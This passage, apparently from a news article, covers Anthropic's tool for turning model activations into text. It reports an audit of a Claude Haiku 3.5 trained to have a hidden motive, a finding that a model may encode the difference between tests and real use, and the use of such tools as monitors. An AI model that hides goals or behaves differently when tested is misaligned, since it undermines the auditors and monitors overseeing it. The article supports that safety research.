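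But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have no direct record of the model's beliefs to compare this with. The figures may also show only that the model encodes the difference between tests and real conversations. As with race in chest X-rays, this doesn't establish that the difference affects what the model does.

To measure success against a known answer, the team used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to have a hidden motive. The motive produced dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. AI auditors with the new tool identified the motive in 12 to 15 percent of attempts, even without access to the training data, compared with less than 3 percent for auditors with other tools. They still failed in most attempts, and a motive that arises by accident may be harder to find than one that researchers planted.

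The descriptions also include made-up details. One mentioned a phrase about wearing a white jacket that wasn't in the text. A reader can catch this kind of error by checking the text, but can't catch a false claim about the model's reasoning that way. Anthropic therefore looks for themes that recur across descriptions and tries to confirm them by other methods. Ideas without names, like the chess concepts, may be especially hard to capture because descriptions have to use existing words.

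In May 2026, Anthropic considered that the method required too much computation for large-scale monitoring during training, since it generates hundreds of words or word fragments for each list of numbers it reads. By December, according to Lindsey, the company was running monitors based on tools of this kind on models in use. The team had found it difficult to explain completely how a model works, and had shifted towards research that could improve safety within about 18 months. Lindsey reports that translation into text is proving workable but is not yet reliable enough to be a main safeguard.
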